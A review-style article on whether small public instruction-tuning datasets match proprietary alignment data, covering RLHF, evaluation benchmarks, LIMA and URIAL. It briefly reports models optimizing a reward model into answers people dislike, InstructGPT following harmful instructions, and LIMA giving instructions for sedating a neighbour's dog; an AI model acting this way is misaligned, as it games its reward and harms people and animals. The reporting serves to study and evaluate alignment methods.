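# Can small public instruction datasets match proprietary alignment data?

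## How a base model becomes an assistant, and what counts as a match

A large language model starts as a *base model*, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers then turn it into an assistant such as ChatGPT through *post-training*, a shorter phase in which the model trains on example conversations, judgements about which of two answers is better, and tasks whose answers a program can check. Companies have spent heavily on data for this phase and keep most of it private. Other researchers have repeatedly claimed to match the result with one thousand or tens of thousands of examples that anyone can download. These claims are hard to compare because their definitions of "small public dataset" and "match" differ.

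### What post-training changes

A base model may not answer a question, because it continues the text it is given, and in ordinary text one question often follows another. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, gives the example "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. After post-training, it answers that the capital is Paris.

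Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, showed the same thing with GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time. They asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, and it produced three more story assignments. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after post-training, wrote the story. The researchers chose their example prompts to show this difference. Adding a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt narrowed the gap without any training. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the examples 71% of the time. This fits the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the claim that a model learns its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to answer in.

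### Training on examples, preferences and checkable tasks

The first step is usually *instruction tuning*, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT): the model trains to reproduce example responses to prompts. For a prompt $x$ and a response made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to the next token. The loss falls as the model puts more probability on the response in the dataset. It has the same form as the pretraining loss, except that the sum usually runs over the response alone, so the model learns to answer prompts and not to write them. Whoever wrote the responses is therefore the teacher, which will matter below.

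Writing good responses is slow, and people often find it easier to say which of two is better. A *reward model* turns such preference data into a score. At OpenAI, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of $K$ responses yields $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs, so nine responses give 36. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model $r_\theta$ on

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l)} \Big[ \log \sigma\big( r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l) \big) \Big]$$

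Here $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The formula assumes that the gap between two scores determines the chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's. Only the difference between scores matters, so a single score has no meaning on its own.

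In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the assistant then trains to score well under the reward model. Leaving out an optional term that mixes in pretraining text, it maximizes

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\phi} \left[ r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The second part is a penalty for drift. It grows when the new model $\pi_\phi$ gives its responses much more probability than the starting model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ did, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model that optimizes hard for the reward model's score will find answers that score well but that people don't like. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method, trains on the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model.

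Some tasks can be graded without modeling human preferences. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) takes its reward from a program, which might compare a final number with the known answer or run the model's code against tests. Its data consists of tasks and checkers, with no written responses. Companies now rely on it heavily. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how recipes moved from the InstructGPT sequence to large-scale RLVR and then to training many specialist models and merging them.

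*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The word covers two practices, which Finbarr Timbers separates in the Interconnects podcast *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*: distilling the leading closed models, and distilling a lab's own specialist maths or coding models back into one general model. Only the first gives a developer access to another company's work.

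### Small, public and independent are different properties

People who say that "open data" has caught up often mean that the dataset is small, that anyone can download it, and that it was made without using a proprietary model. A dataset can have any of these properties without the others.

InstructGPT used little data by later standards. Ouyang and colleagues worked with about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts for supervised training, 33,000 for the reward model, and 31,000 unlabeled prompts for reinforcement learning. All of this data was private. The same researchers also tested FLAN and T0, two public compilations of language tasks with instructions attached, using about a million training examples from each. The company therefore had the smaller dataset, the reverse of the comparison people now describe.

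What counts as small also depends on the job. Lambert says in *Lecture 2* that a single domain can take as little as 1,000 to 10,000 good samples, while a general model ready for further post-training takes around a million prompts. The RLHF Book chapter adds that small, focused datasets can do well on chat, provided the model doesn't also need harder skills such as maths and code.

People who claim parity most often overlook whether the public dataset is independent of proprietary alignment data. No Robots, a public set of about 10,000 human-made examples, is independent. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a set of maths problems with Python solutions, all written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, a model that had already been through OpenAI's private post-training. Such a dataset still depends on proprietary alignment data, even when it is posted online for anyone to use. If a student model trained on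 it matches a company's assistant, the experiment shows that a modest dataset can *transmit* the effect of proprietary alignment data, but not that the same result was possible without that data.

In his lecture, Lambert names both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as models that generate good responses for SFT datasets. Meta publishes Llama's weights but not its alignment data, so a dataset generated with Llama avoids closed models yet still depends on a company's private data.

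### Four things "match" can mean

In a **human preference** test, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The *win rate* is the share of prompts on which one model's response is preferred, and it can change a lot depending on how ties are counted. A model that wins 20% of comparisons, ties 30% and loses 50% "wins or ties" half the time. Some noise is also unavoidable because raters disagree. OpenAI's trained contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Preference also doesn't measure knowledge. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but that doesn't mean the smaller model knows as much.

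**Model-judge win rate.** Human raters are expensive, so researchers often use a strong language model as the judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts with votes from experts and from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote on the answers. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The paper also found biases. When the researchers showed GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped their order, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. When they lengthened an answer by repeating its list in other words, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the longer version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%.

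One of the paper's own illustrations shows a different weakness. Asked to explain how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life, LLaMA-13B, a base model, repeated itself. Vicuna-13B, the same model after tuning on conversations, gave three examples, and GPT-4 called its answer accurate. But the first example claims that bond purchases may raise the cost of mortgages and car loans, which is backwards because buying bonds tends to lower interest rates. Vicuna's answer was still better than LLaMA's, but a judge that rewards confident, well-organized explanations will miss some of the differences between a good imitation and a good assistant.

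**On tests with right answers**, a program compares each answer with a key or checks it against a rule. The resulting scores take little effort to produce and are repeatable, but they can miss the effect of post-training altogether. Zheng and colleagues point out that MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, cannot effectively distinguish base models from the assistants that users strongly prefer.

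An assistant has to be reliable in long conversations, on odd requests, and when someone asks for help with something harmful. InstructGPT was not, despite its wins. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories instead of rejecting the premise. It did worse as instructions added more constraints, and in most cases it followed instructions even when the result could do harm. An average win rate over ordinary prompts measures almost none of this.

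### What the common benchmarks measure

*MT-Bench*, from Zheng and colleagues, consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, with GPT-4 as judge. Its main limitation here is that it often can't separate models. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, compared 20 leading models and found that MT-Bench gave non-overlapping confidence intervals for only 22.6% of the pairs. Two models with the same score may well differ, so a tie is weak evidence of a match. GPT-4 also grades maths badly without a reference solution. It accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, and in 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution.

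*AlpacaEval 2* sends 805 single instructions to the model under test and compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo, which also acts as judge. The judge returns a probability of preferring the tested model, and the win rate averages those probabilities, so an even call counts as half a win. Longer answers do better. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told the baseline model itself to be concise and then to be detailed, and its win rate against its own normal answers went from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

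$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big( \theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b} \tanh\!\big(\Delta_{\text{len}} / s\big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x \Big)$$

The terms stand for the quality of model $m$ against baseline $b$, the difference in length $\Delta_{\text{len}}$ (with $s$ its standard deviation), and the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of instruction $x$. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate if the answers were equally long. This correction narrowed the swing in win rate to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Open models that had been through RLHF fell furthest in the ranking, which suggests that some earlier claims to have caught up with proprietary models rested on long answers. The correction covers only length, so a preference for lists or for GPT-4's style still affects the score.

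*Arena-Hard*, from Li and colleagues, has 500 difficult prompts drawn from 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries. A model judge compares each response with a GPT-4 baseline, with the two shown in both orders. The benchmark separated 87.4% of the model pairs. The selection removed multi-turn conversations and everything not in English, and favoured well-defined technical problems, so the benchmark doesn't test long exchanges and barely tests casual ones. Benchmark designers often report correlation with Chatbot Arena, but the figure can differ between studies of the same benchmark. Dubois and colleagues reported 0.98 for corrected AlpacaEval using 38 models, while Li and colleagues got 0.92 using 20, probably in part because their models were more closely matched and so harder to rank.

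*IFEval* scores responses with code instead of a judge. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents its roughly 500 prompts, which contain 25 types of instruction that a program can verify, such as a minimum of 400 words or three mentions of a keyword. The program doesn't check the quality of the content, so a useless response can pass. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) notes another gap, which is instructions that conflict with the habits a model picks up in training.

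*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced *GSM8K*, a set of 8,500 grade-school maths word problems. It does not measure tone, safety or open-ended help, and narrow training can raise scores sharply. Training on *TinyGSM*, whose problems are written in the same style, raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 44.6% to 68.2%.

These measures can give opposite results for the same data, so whether less data is enough can depend on the test. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared methods for picking a better subset of an instruction dataset. The subsets improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset did consistently better on IFEval.

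### Holding the base model fixed

An assistant's quality depends on its base model at least as much as on its post-training data, so a comparison of datasets should use the same base model throughout. In OpenAI's 2022 study, Ouyang and colleagues did this by tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the base model for InstructGPT, on FLAN and on T0. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

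That result mixes the effects of data and method, because InstructGPT had RLHF and the models it was compared with did not. A cleaner comparison is with GPT-3 after supervised training on the private demonstrations alone, against which the FLAN and T0 models won only 29.8% and 26.8% of the time. With the same base model and kind of training, about 13,000 private prompts produced better results than a million public examples. This is strong evidence that the number of examples wasn't the deciding factor, but weaker evidence that private data is special. The test prompts came from OpenAI's customers, as did most of the private training prompts, while the public datasets were weighted towards classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what those customers wanted. A public dataset closer to real use might have done far better.

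Many published comparisons don't use the same base model. AlpacaEval scores a model against GPT-4 Turbo, whose base, data and training method all differ from those of nearly every model tested. LIMA (2023) compares a model tuned on 1,000 examples with GPT-4, Claude and Bard. If a model tuned on a small dataset loses, it may have worse data or just a weaker base, and if it ties with an older chatbot, the reason may be newer pretraining. When a company releases both a base model and the assistant it built from that base, as Meta has done with Llama, outsiders can tune the same base on public data and compare the two assistants.

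## LIMA: 1,000 examples against GPT-4, Claude and Bard

In *LIMA* (short for "Less Is More for Alignment"), Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known claim that a tiny dataset is enough. The researchers, most of them at Meta, tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, without preference data or reinforcement learning. They then asked people to compare the resulting model, also called LIMA, with assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

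The experiment tested the superficial alignment hypothesis, which the paper introduced. It holds that nearly all of a model's abilities come from pretraining, and that alignment only selects a format for answering users. A base model can already continue a textbook, a forum quarrel or a recipe, each in its own style. On this view, tuning only has to select the style of a helpful answer, so a small set of examples should be enough.

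LIMA can show how well a model performs after training on 1,000 examples, but good performance wouldn't prove the paper's hypothesis. A small set might work well because the model learns new skills quickly, and the paper sets no standard for what counts as sufficient. Later researchers tested the hypothesis more directly.

### Building the 1,000 examples

Three quarters of the examples come from websites where people answer each other's questions or writing prompts. Zhou and colleagues wrote most of the rest.

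| Source | Examples | Average prompt (tokens) | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 119 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 34 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 236 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 40 | 334 |

LIMA's 1,000 training examples total about 750,000 tokens. Based on average response lengths, wikiHow supplied a fifth of the examples but roughly half of the response text, so much of the training was on long how-to articles.

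Stack Exchange is a network of 179 question-and-answer sites. The researchers dropped five niche sites and split the rest into 75 on science and technology and 99 on other topics, such as cooking and travel. They drew 200 examples from each group with a sampling temperature of 3, which reduces the share taken from the largest sites. In the usual form of this technique, the chance of drawing an example from a site with $n$ questions is proportional to $n^{1/3}$, so a site 1,000 times the size of another supplies only 10 times as many examples.

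From each site, LIMA took the highest-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone, and kept the top answer to each if it scored at least 10. An automatic filter removed answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers written in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers. It also removed links and images but kept lists and code blocks.

wikiHow needed less work because its moderators already keep the articles to a high standard. The researchers picked a category, then an article, and used the title as the prompt and the body as the response. Reddit needed more, since its most upvoted replies tend to be jokes, so they chose the 150 stories and poems by hand. The 50 items from Super-Natural Instructions, a public collection of language tasks, cover jobs such as summarizing and paraphrasing, with one example per task.

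The researchers answered their own 200 prompts in a consistent tone, that of a helpful assistant. Many answers acknowledge the question before answering it. Preliminary experiments suggested that this consistency improved the model, perhaps because the opening helps it begin reasoning. Thirteen of the prompts are requests for something harmful, which the researchers declined in part or in full, explaining why.

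LIMA's data is small and public, and it doesn't depend on proprietary alignment data because people, not a company's AI assistant, wrote the answers. Many later datasets lack this combination. GAIR's *Dataset for LIMA*, the copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has 1,030 training examples (the original 1,000 plus 30 dialogues added later) and the 300 test prompts. Its licence prohibits commercial use.

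### Training, and picking a checkpoint by hand

Training used the ordinary supervised loss for 15 passes over the data in batches of 32 examples, or fewer than 500 updates of the model's weights.

Developers often decide when to stop by watching *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token on text held out from training:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

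Low perplexity means a model predicts the text well. LIMA's perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose during training, which normally signals overfitting. But when Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the model's answers, the grades rose too. One plausible reason is that perplexity rises when a model favors one good wording and the held-out answer uses another.

Perplexity was a misleading guide to answer quality, so the researchers used 50 development prompts to choose a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) by hand from between the 5th and 10th passes through the training data. The figure of 1,000 examples leaves out these human judgments about which version answered best, which are a small amount of preference data applied outside the training loop.

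### What 43% means

The test set had 300 prompts. Seventy came from Reddit's r/AskReddit, and a second group of authors wrote the other 230. The two groups were supposed to work separately, but according to the paper they had "significant contact" and shared assumptions that show in the data. In a sample of 50 test prompts, 43 had a training example in a related format. So the test suited LIMA somewhat better than a random sample of user requests would have.

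For each prompt, crowd workers compared LIMA's response with another model's and said which was significantly better, or that neither was. They preferred LIMA's response or called a tie in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003 (OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF).

*MetaAI*, a sharply critical online review of the paper, transcribes the wins, ties and losses behind these results from the paper's chart. The last two columns below show the recalculated win rate, first counting each tie as half a win and then leaving ties out.

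| Rival | LIMA preferred | Neither | Rival preferred | Ties as half | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 30.5% | 24% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 35% | 31% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45.5% | 44% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54.5% | 56% |
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 63.5% | 67% |

Raters strictly preferred GPT-4 in 57% of cases and LIMA in 18%. If ties counted for GPT-4 instead, GPT-4 would be equal or preferred in 82% of cases. The "neither" option on the form was that neither answer was *significantly* better, so a rater with a mild preference for GPT-4 would have chosen that option even without considering the answers equally good.

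Some readers misinterpreted the 43% figure. The Decoder's *Meta's new LIMA language model reaches GPT-4 level* reported that evaluators preferred LIMA's answers to GPT-4's 43% of the time, but the true share was less than half that.

If the 300 prompts are treated as independent, the gap between wins and losses has a margin of error of about 10 points. LIMA's 9-point lead over DaVinci003 and 9-point deficit against Bard fall within that margin, so those two results are uncertain. Its losses to Claude and GPT-4 and its win over Alpaca are well outside the margin.

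Crowd workers agreed with each other fairly well, scoring 82%, but the measure was generous. It gave two raters a full point for the same verdict and half a point if only one of them called a tie. A rater who called every comparison a tie would score above 60%, so the 82% isn't comparable with the 73% that OpenAI reported for its contractors. GPT-4's agreement with the crowd workers was 78%. As a judge, GPT-4 preferred LIMA's answers to its own in 19% of cases, close to the human figure.

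A later test with different prompts gave a similar ranking. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports results from the original AlpacaEval, which had the same 805 instructions as AlpacaEval 2 but used text-davinci-003 as the baseline. Five of the paper's eight authors had also worked on LIMA. With GPT-4 as judge, LIMA beat the baseline in 62.7% of comparisons, Claude in 88.4%, ChatGPT (which the human study left out) in 89.4% and GPT-4 in 95.3%.

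These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the alignment data, because GPT-4, Claude, Bard and DaVinci003 all started from different base models than LIMA, and only OpenAI could have tuned GPT-4's base model on the LIMA set. The only rival with the same base model was Alpaca 65B, which the researchers made by tuning LLaMA 65B on 52,000 public examples written by an OpenAI model. Raters preferred LIMA to Alpaca by two to one. This is good evidence that a small set can beat a much larger one, but it doesn't show how a small set compares with private data, because Alpaca's examples were also public.

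The GPT-4, Claude and Bard answers also date from April 2023. Where LIMA matched one of these chatbots, the result applies only to the version available then.

Some of these products may have trained on millions of real user prompts, which makes them a high bar, so Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers without comparing them to another model's. They found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt, including 25 they rated excellent. On 20 prompts of kinds absent from the training set, such as a request for a stand-up routine, nine answers were excellent and four failed. The sample is small and the graders had built the model, but LIMA evidently wasn't just repeating formats from its training set.

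### Diversity, quality and quantity

The researchers then asked why so few examples had worked. They trained LLaMA 7B, a much smaller base model, on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade its answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Most runs used 2,000 examples because training a model this small on 1,000 was less stable.

**Prompt diversity.** A model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples scored significantly higher than one trained on 2,000 wikiHow articles. Both sources have good responses, but every wikiHow prompt is a "how to" question. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison changes more than diversity. In the LIMA set, wikiHow responses are over three times as long as Stack Exchange ones and read more like articles than replies to a person. Either difference could have lowered the wikiHow model's score. A cleaner test would have held the source fixed and varied the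 range of topics.

**Response quality.** A model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples scored 0.5 points higher than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered examples. This comparison is the best controlled because both sets come from the same source. But the filters selected at once for a high score from other users, a minimum length, an impersonal voice and tidy formatting, and they didn't check whether an answer was correct.

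The grading scale makes this harder to interpret. Its top grade goes to responses that are easy to read by "explicitly using headings, bullet points, or numbered lists", and a 4 already requires a detailed answer. A model that had learned only to write longer, tidier answers would gain on this scale. *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Instruction Fine-Tuning* gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. That study picked the 1,000 longest responses from Alpaca, using no other filter. With GPT-4 as judge, the model trained on them beat a model trained on LIMA's set in 46.3% of comparisons, tied in 25.4% and lost in 28.3%. A second judge, Google's PaLM 2, gave nearly the same split. The result shows that careful human curation isn't necessary to reach LIMA's score with a model judge, but not that the long Alpaca answers were better, since both judges may favour length for its own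 sake.

**Quantity.** The researchers trained on increasingly large samples of filtered Stack Exchange data, up to 16 times the smallest, and the scores stayed flat. The experiment varied quantity within a single source, so it doesn't prove that more alignment data doesn't help, though people often cite it as proof. Each added example was another Stack Exchange question and answer in the same style, with no stories, summaries or refusals among them. If the larger samples followed the same selection rule, they also had to include lower-scoring questions. The result supports the narrower claim that more of the same kind of data doesn't help a 7-billion-parameter model, as measured by ChatGPT's grades. LIMA itself limits the diminishing returns to data added without also adding prompt diversity.

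More data did help when it was both good and varied. Li and colleagues started from 3,200 human-written examples, had a model write instructions to fit passages from the web, and kept only the pairs that the model itself rated highly. For LLaMA 7B, the win rate against text-davinci-003 rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of these examples, but it didn't rise without the quality filter. Both the 7B and 65B models were still improving at 40,000 examples. With 45,000 examples in total, LLaMA 65B won 83.7% of comparisons, while LIMA, which used the same base model, won 62.7%. Li and colleagues contrast their finding with the LIMA result.

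### What 30 dialogues and 13 refusals taught

All of LIMA's original examples are single exchanges. To test whether the model could still hold a conversation, Zhou and colleagues ran 10 live chats with it. It referred to earlier turns more coherently than they had expected, but in 6 of the 10 chats it failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. Its coherent replies weren't always correct. Its description of the Apollo 11 landing had Buzz Aldrin stepping onto the Moon before Neil Armstrong.

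They then added 30 dialogues, 10 they wrote themselves and 20 adapted from comment threads on Stack Exchange, and retrained from the base model on all 1,030 examples. In new chats with the same opening prompts, the share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. They judged the new model's conversation as a whole significantly better in 7 of 10 cases and tied in the other 3.

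This may be the paper's best evidence for the hypothesis. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model to track a conversation from nothing, and more likely brought out an ability it already had. A smaller trial also supports the hypothesis. LIMA often ignored requests for a particular structure until the researchers added six training examples with format constraints, such as a product page with set headings. It could then write a marketing plan with the sections a user asked for, although the training data had no marketing plans. However, the researchers show only two such outputs, and the dialogue result rests on 10 conversations that they graded themselves.

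LIMA did less well at refusing harmful requests. Its training data included only 13 examples of sensitive prompts. The researchers tested it on 30 such prompts from the test set and judged 80% of its responses safe, including 6 of the 10 responses to prompts with malicious intent. LIMA refused to give out a celebrity's address. But when someone wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet, it recommended a sedating antihistamine and gave instructions for using it. LIMA was more likely to answer unsafely when the malicious intent was only implied.

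Four unsafe answers out of 10 is a poor record for a public model, though with so few prompts the true rate could be much lower or higher. The researchers didn't run the same prompts on GPT-4, Claude or Bard, so the test doesn't show how far behind LIMA was. *MetaAI* criticizes this omission and adds that people who write their own attack prompts learn mainly about the attacks they can think of. It also argues that companies use RLHF largely to make a model safe and consistent, in which case a preference test on mostly ordinary prompts misses much of what the private data was for. This is a fair objection to the LIMA paper's claim that its results show pretraining matters more than large-scale RLHF.

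Zhou and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their work. Writing and selecting such examples takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale up. LIMA is also less robust than a commercial product, since an adversarial prompt or an unlucky random sample can often produce a weak response.

### The same data on benchmarks

*MetaAI* also criticizes the LIMA researchers for running no standard benchmarks. A reader replied in the comments that human evaluation is usually better evidence, because test questions leak into training data and many benchmarks are poorly designed. Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) soon supplied the missing benchmark results in *LIMIT*, using other base models.

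The researchers tuned MPT-7B and MPT-30B, two open base models from MosaicML, on LIMA's 1,000 examples and on two larger public sets, Instruct-v1 and Instruct-v3. Instruct-v1 has 59,300 examples of general instructions. Instruct-v3 has 56,200 examples and adds maths, database queries and many questions about long passages. They also trained on random subsets of each larger set, and on subsets combined with LIMA.

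The researchers then tested each model in two ways. First, they ran it on 34 benchmarks with known answers, scaling the scores so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Second, they had GPT-4 compare the model's answers to LIMA's 300 test prompts with answers from the same base model tuned on LIMA alone. They required GPT-4 to choose a winner and discarded the few pairs it still ranked as equal.

| Base model | Training data | Examples | Benchmark average | Preferred to the LIMA-tuned model |
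|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | None | 0 | 0.333 | |
| | LIMA | 1,000 | 0.341 | |
| | Part of Instruct-v1 | 5,000 | 0.356 | 40.9% |
| | All of Instruct-v1 | 59,300 | 0.360 | 45.3% |
| | LIMA and part of Instruct-v1 | 6,000 | 0.349 | 65.1% |
| MPT-30B | None | 0 | 0.429 | |
| | LIMA | 1,000 | 0.439 | |
| | Part of Instruct-v3 | 1,000 | 0.466 | 20.5% |
| | All of Instruct-v3 | 56,200 | 0.461 | 39.3% |
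| | LIMA and part of Instruct-v3 | 2,000 | 0.452 | 46.7% |

On the benchmarks, training on a small random sample worked about as well as training on the full dataset it came from. MPT-30B scored slightly higher with 1,000 examples from Instruct-v3 than with all 56,200. It did worse with LIMA's 1,000 than with either, so the kind of example mattered more than the number. The gap between LIMA and the full Instruct-v3 set comes entirely from reading comprehension, where MPT-30B scored 0.456 with LIMA and 0.602 with Instruct-v3, which contains many reading-comprehension exercises. Across the other four categories, LIMA was slightly ahead on average.

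GPT-4's verdicts, by contrast, favoured the LIMA-tuned model over every model trained on Instruct data alone. Jha and colleagues conclude that a dataset's composition, not its size, determines performance. Their benchmark scores fit that conclusion, but their chat results fit it less well, because going from 1,000 to 56,200 examples of Instruct-v3 nearly doubled the model's win rate against the LIMA-tuned model, from 20.5% to 39.3%. They trained each model only once, so some of that increase could be due to chance, but an increase this large is probably not due to chance alone.

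Mixing the datasets was a reasonable compromise. MPT-7B trained on 6,000 mixed examples beat the LIMA-tuned model in 65.1% of comparisons and scored only about 0.01 lower on the benchmarks than the model trained on the full Instruct-v1 set. MPT-30B trained on 2,000 mixed examples came close to the LIMA-tuned model in chat and scored between the LIMA and Instruct-v3 models on the benchmarks.

LIMA's test prompts suit a model trained on LIMA's data, so Jha and colleagues repeated the comparison with 300 prompts from Instruct-v3, whose questions usually call for short answers. GPT-4 still preferred the LIMA-tuned models to those trained on Instruct data alone. With MPT-30B, it also preferred the LIMA-tuned model to the one trained on the mixture, 66.9% of the time. The LIMA-tuned models tended to write longer answers with more bullet points. Jha and colleagues say GPT-4 may simply prefer more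 verbose answers, but they did not analyse answer lengths.

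## Testing whether fine-tuning teaches only format

If fine-tuning only selects a format, as the superficial alignment hypothesis holds, then showing an untuned model the format in its prompt should work about as well as training it, and extra training examples should stop helping once the model has learned the format. Later researchers found that prompting worked well on single questions but poorly in conversation, and that extra examples kept improving the model's mathematics long after it had learned the format.

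### Prompting an untuned model

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first looked for where tuning changes what a model writes. They gave 1,000 prompts to Llama-2-7b-chat, Meta's tuned assistant, and had it pick its most probable token at each step. At every position, they gave the base model, Llama-2-7b, the same prompt and the answer so far, and recorded where the assistant's next token ranked among the base model's candidates.

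The base model ranked the tuned model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of base and tuned models gave similar results. Many disagreements were over words such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", which open an answer, organize it or decline a request. The two models mostly agreed on words that carried facts. They also disagreed less as an answer went on.

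These figures make the two models look more alike than they are. At each position the base model continues text that the assistant has already written, and it might never have started such an answer on its own. 7.8% of a 200-token answer is about 16 tokens, and any one of them could determine whether the model refuses or which step it takes next in a calculation. Much of any fluent text is also predictable, so two models could agree on most tokens and still differ in ability. The analysis does show that a base model can usually continue a good answer that has already been started.

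Lin and colleagues then used a prompt to get such answers started without changing the model's weights. The prompt, URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), is a fixed text of 1,011 tokens that goes before the user's question. It combines general instructions, taken from Llama-2-chat, with three example questions and answers. The answers engage with the question, use numbered points where suitable, and end with a short summary. One example asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests alternatives.

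To test URIAL, the researchers had GPT-4 grade answers to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and depth, while ChatGPT graded the safety of answers to 200 harmful prompts. With Mistral-7B as the base model, URIAL averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's tuned assistant. With Llama-2-70b, it scored 4.74, compared with 4.67 for Meta's chat model. With the weaker Llama-2-7b, it scored 4.33, slightly below the chat model's 4.47 but far above the base model's 2.90 without examples.

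Style accounts for some of this. Llama-2-7b averaged only 3.18 when it was given examples with plain, basic answers and no accompanying instructions. Lin and colleagues had noticed that ChatGPT and similar assistants often answer in lists, and they wrote their examples to match, so a GPT-4 judge may have rewarded the resemblance. However, people comparing pairs of answers agreed with the GPT-based verdicts 87.8% of the time. URIAL remained weaker than OpenAI's models on coding and maths, and Lin and colleagues say that these tasks and interactive agents may still need tuning.

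### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, ran URIAL on more base models and scored it on MT-Bench's two-turn questions. They compared each prompted base model with the same company's assistant.

| Base model | First question: URIAL | First question: company's assistant | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: company's assistant |
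|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On first questions, URIAL came out ahead only with Mistral-7B v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. With newer models it fell well behind. The GPT-4 row is unusual because OpenAI gave these researchers access to the base model, which outsiders rarely get. With three examples in its prompt, the base model came within a point of the released GPT-4 on first questions and trailed it by four points on follow-ups.

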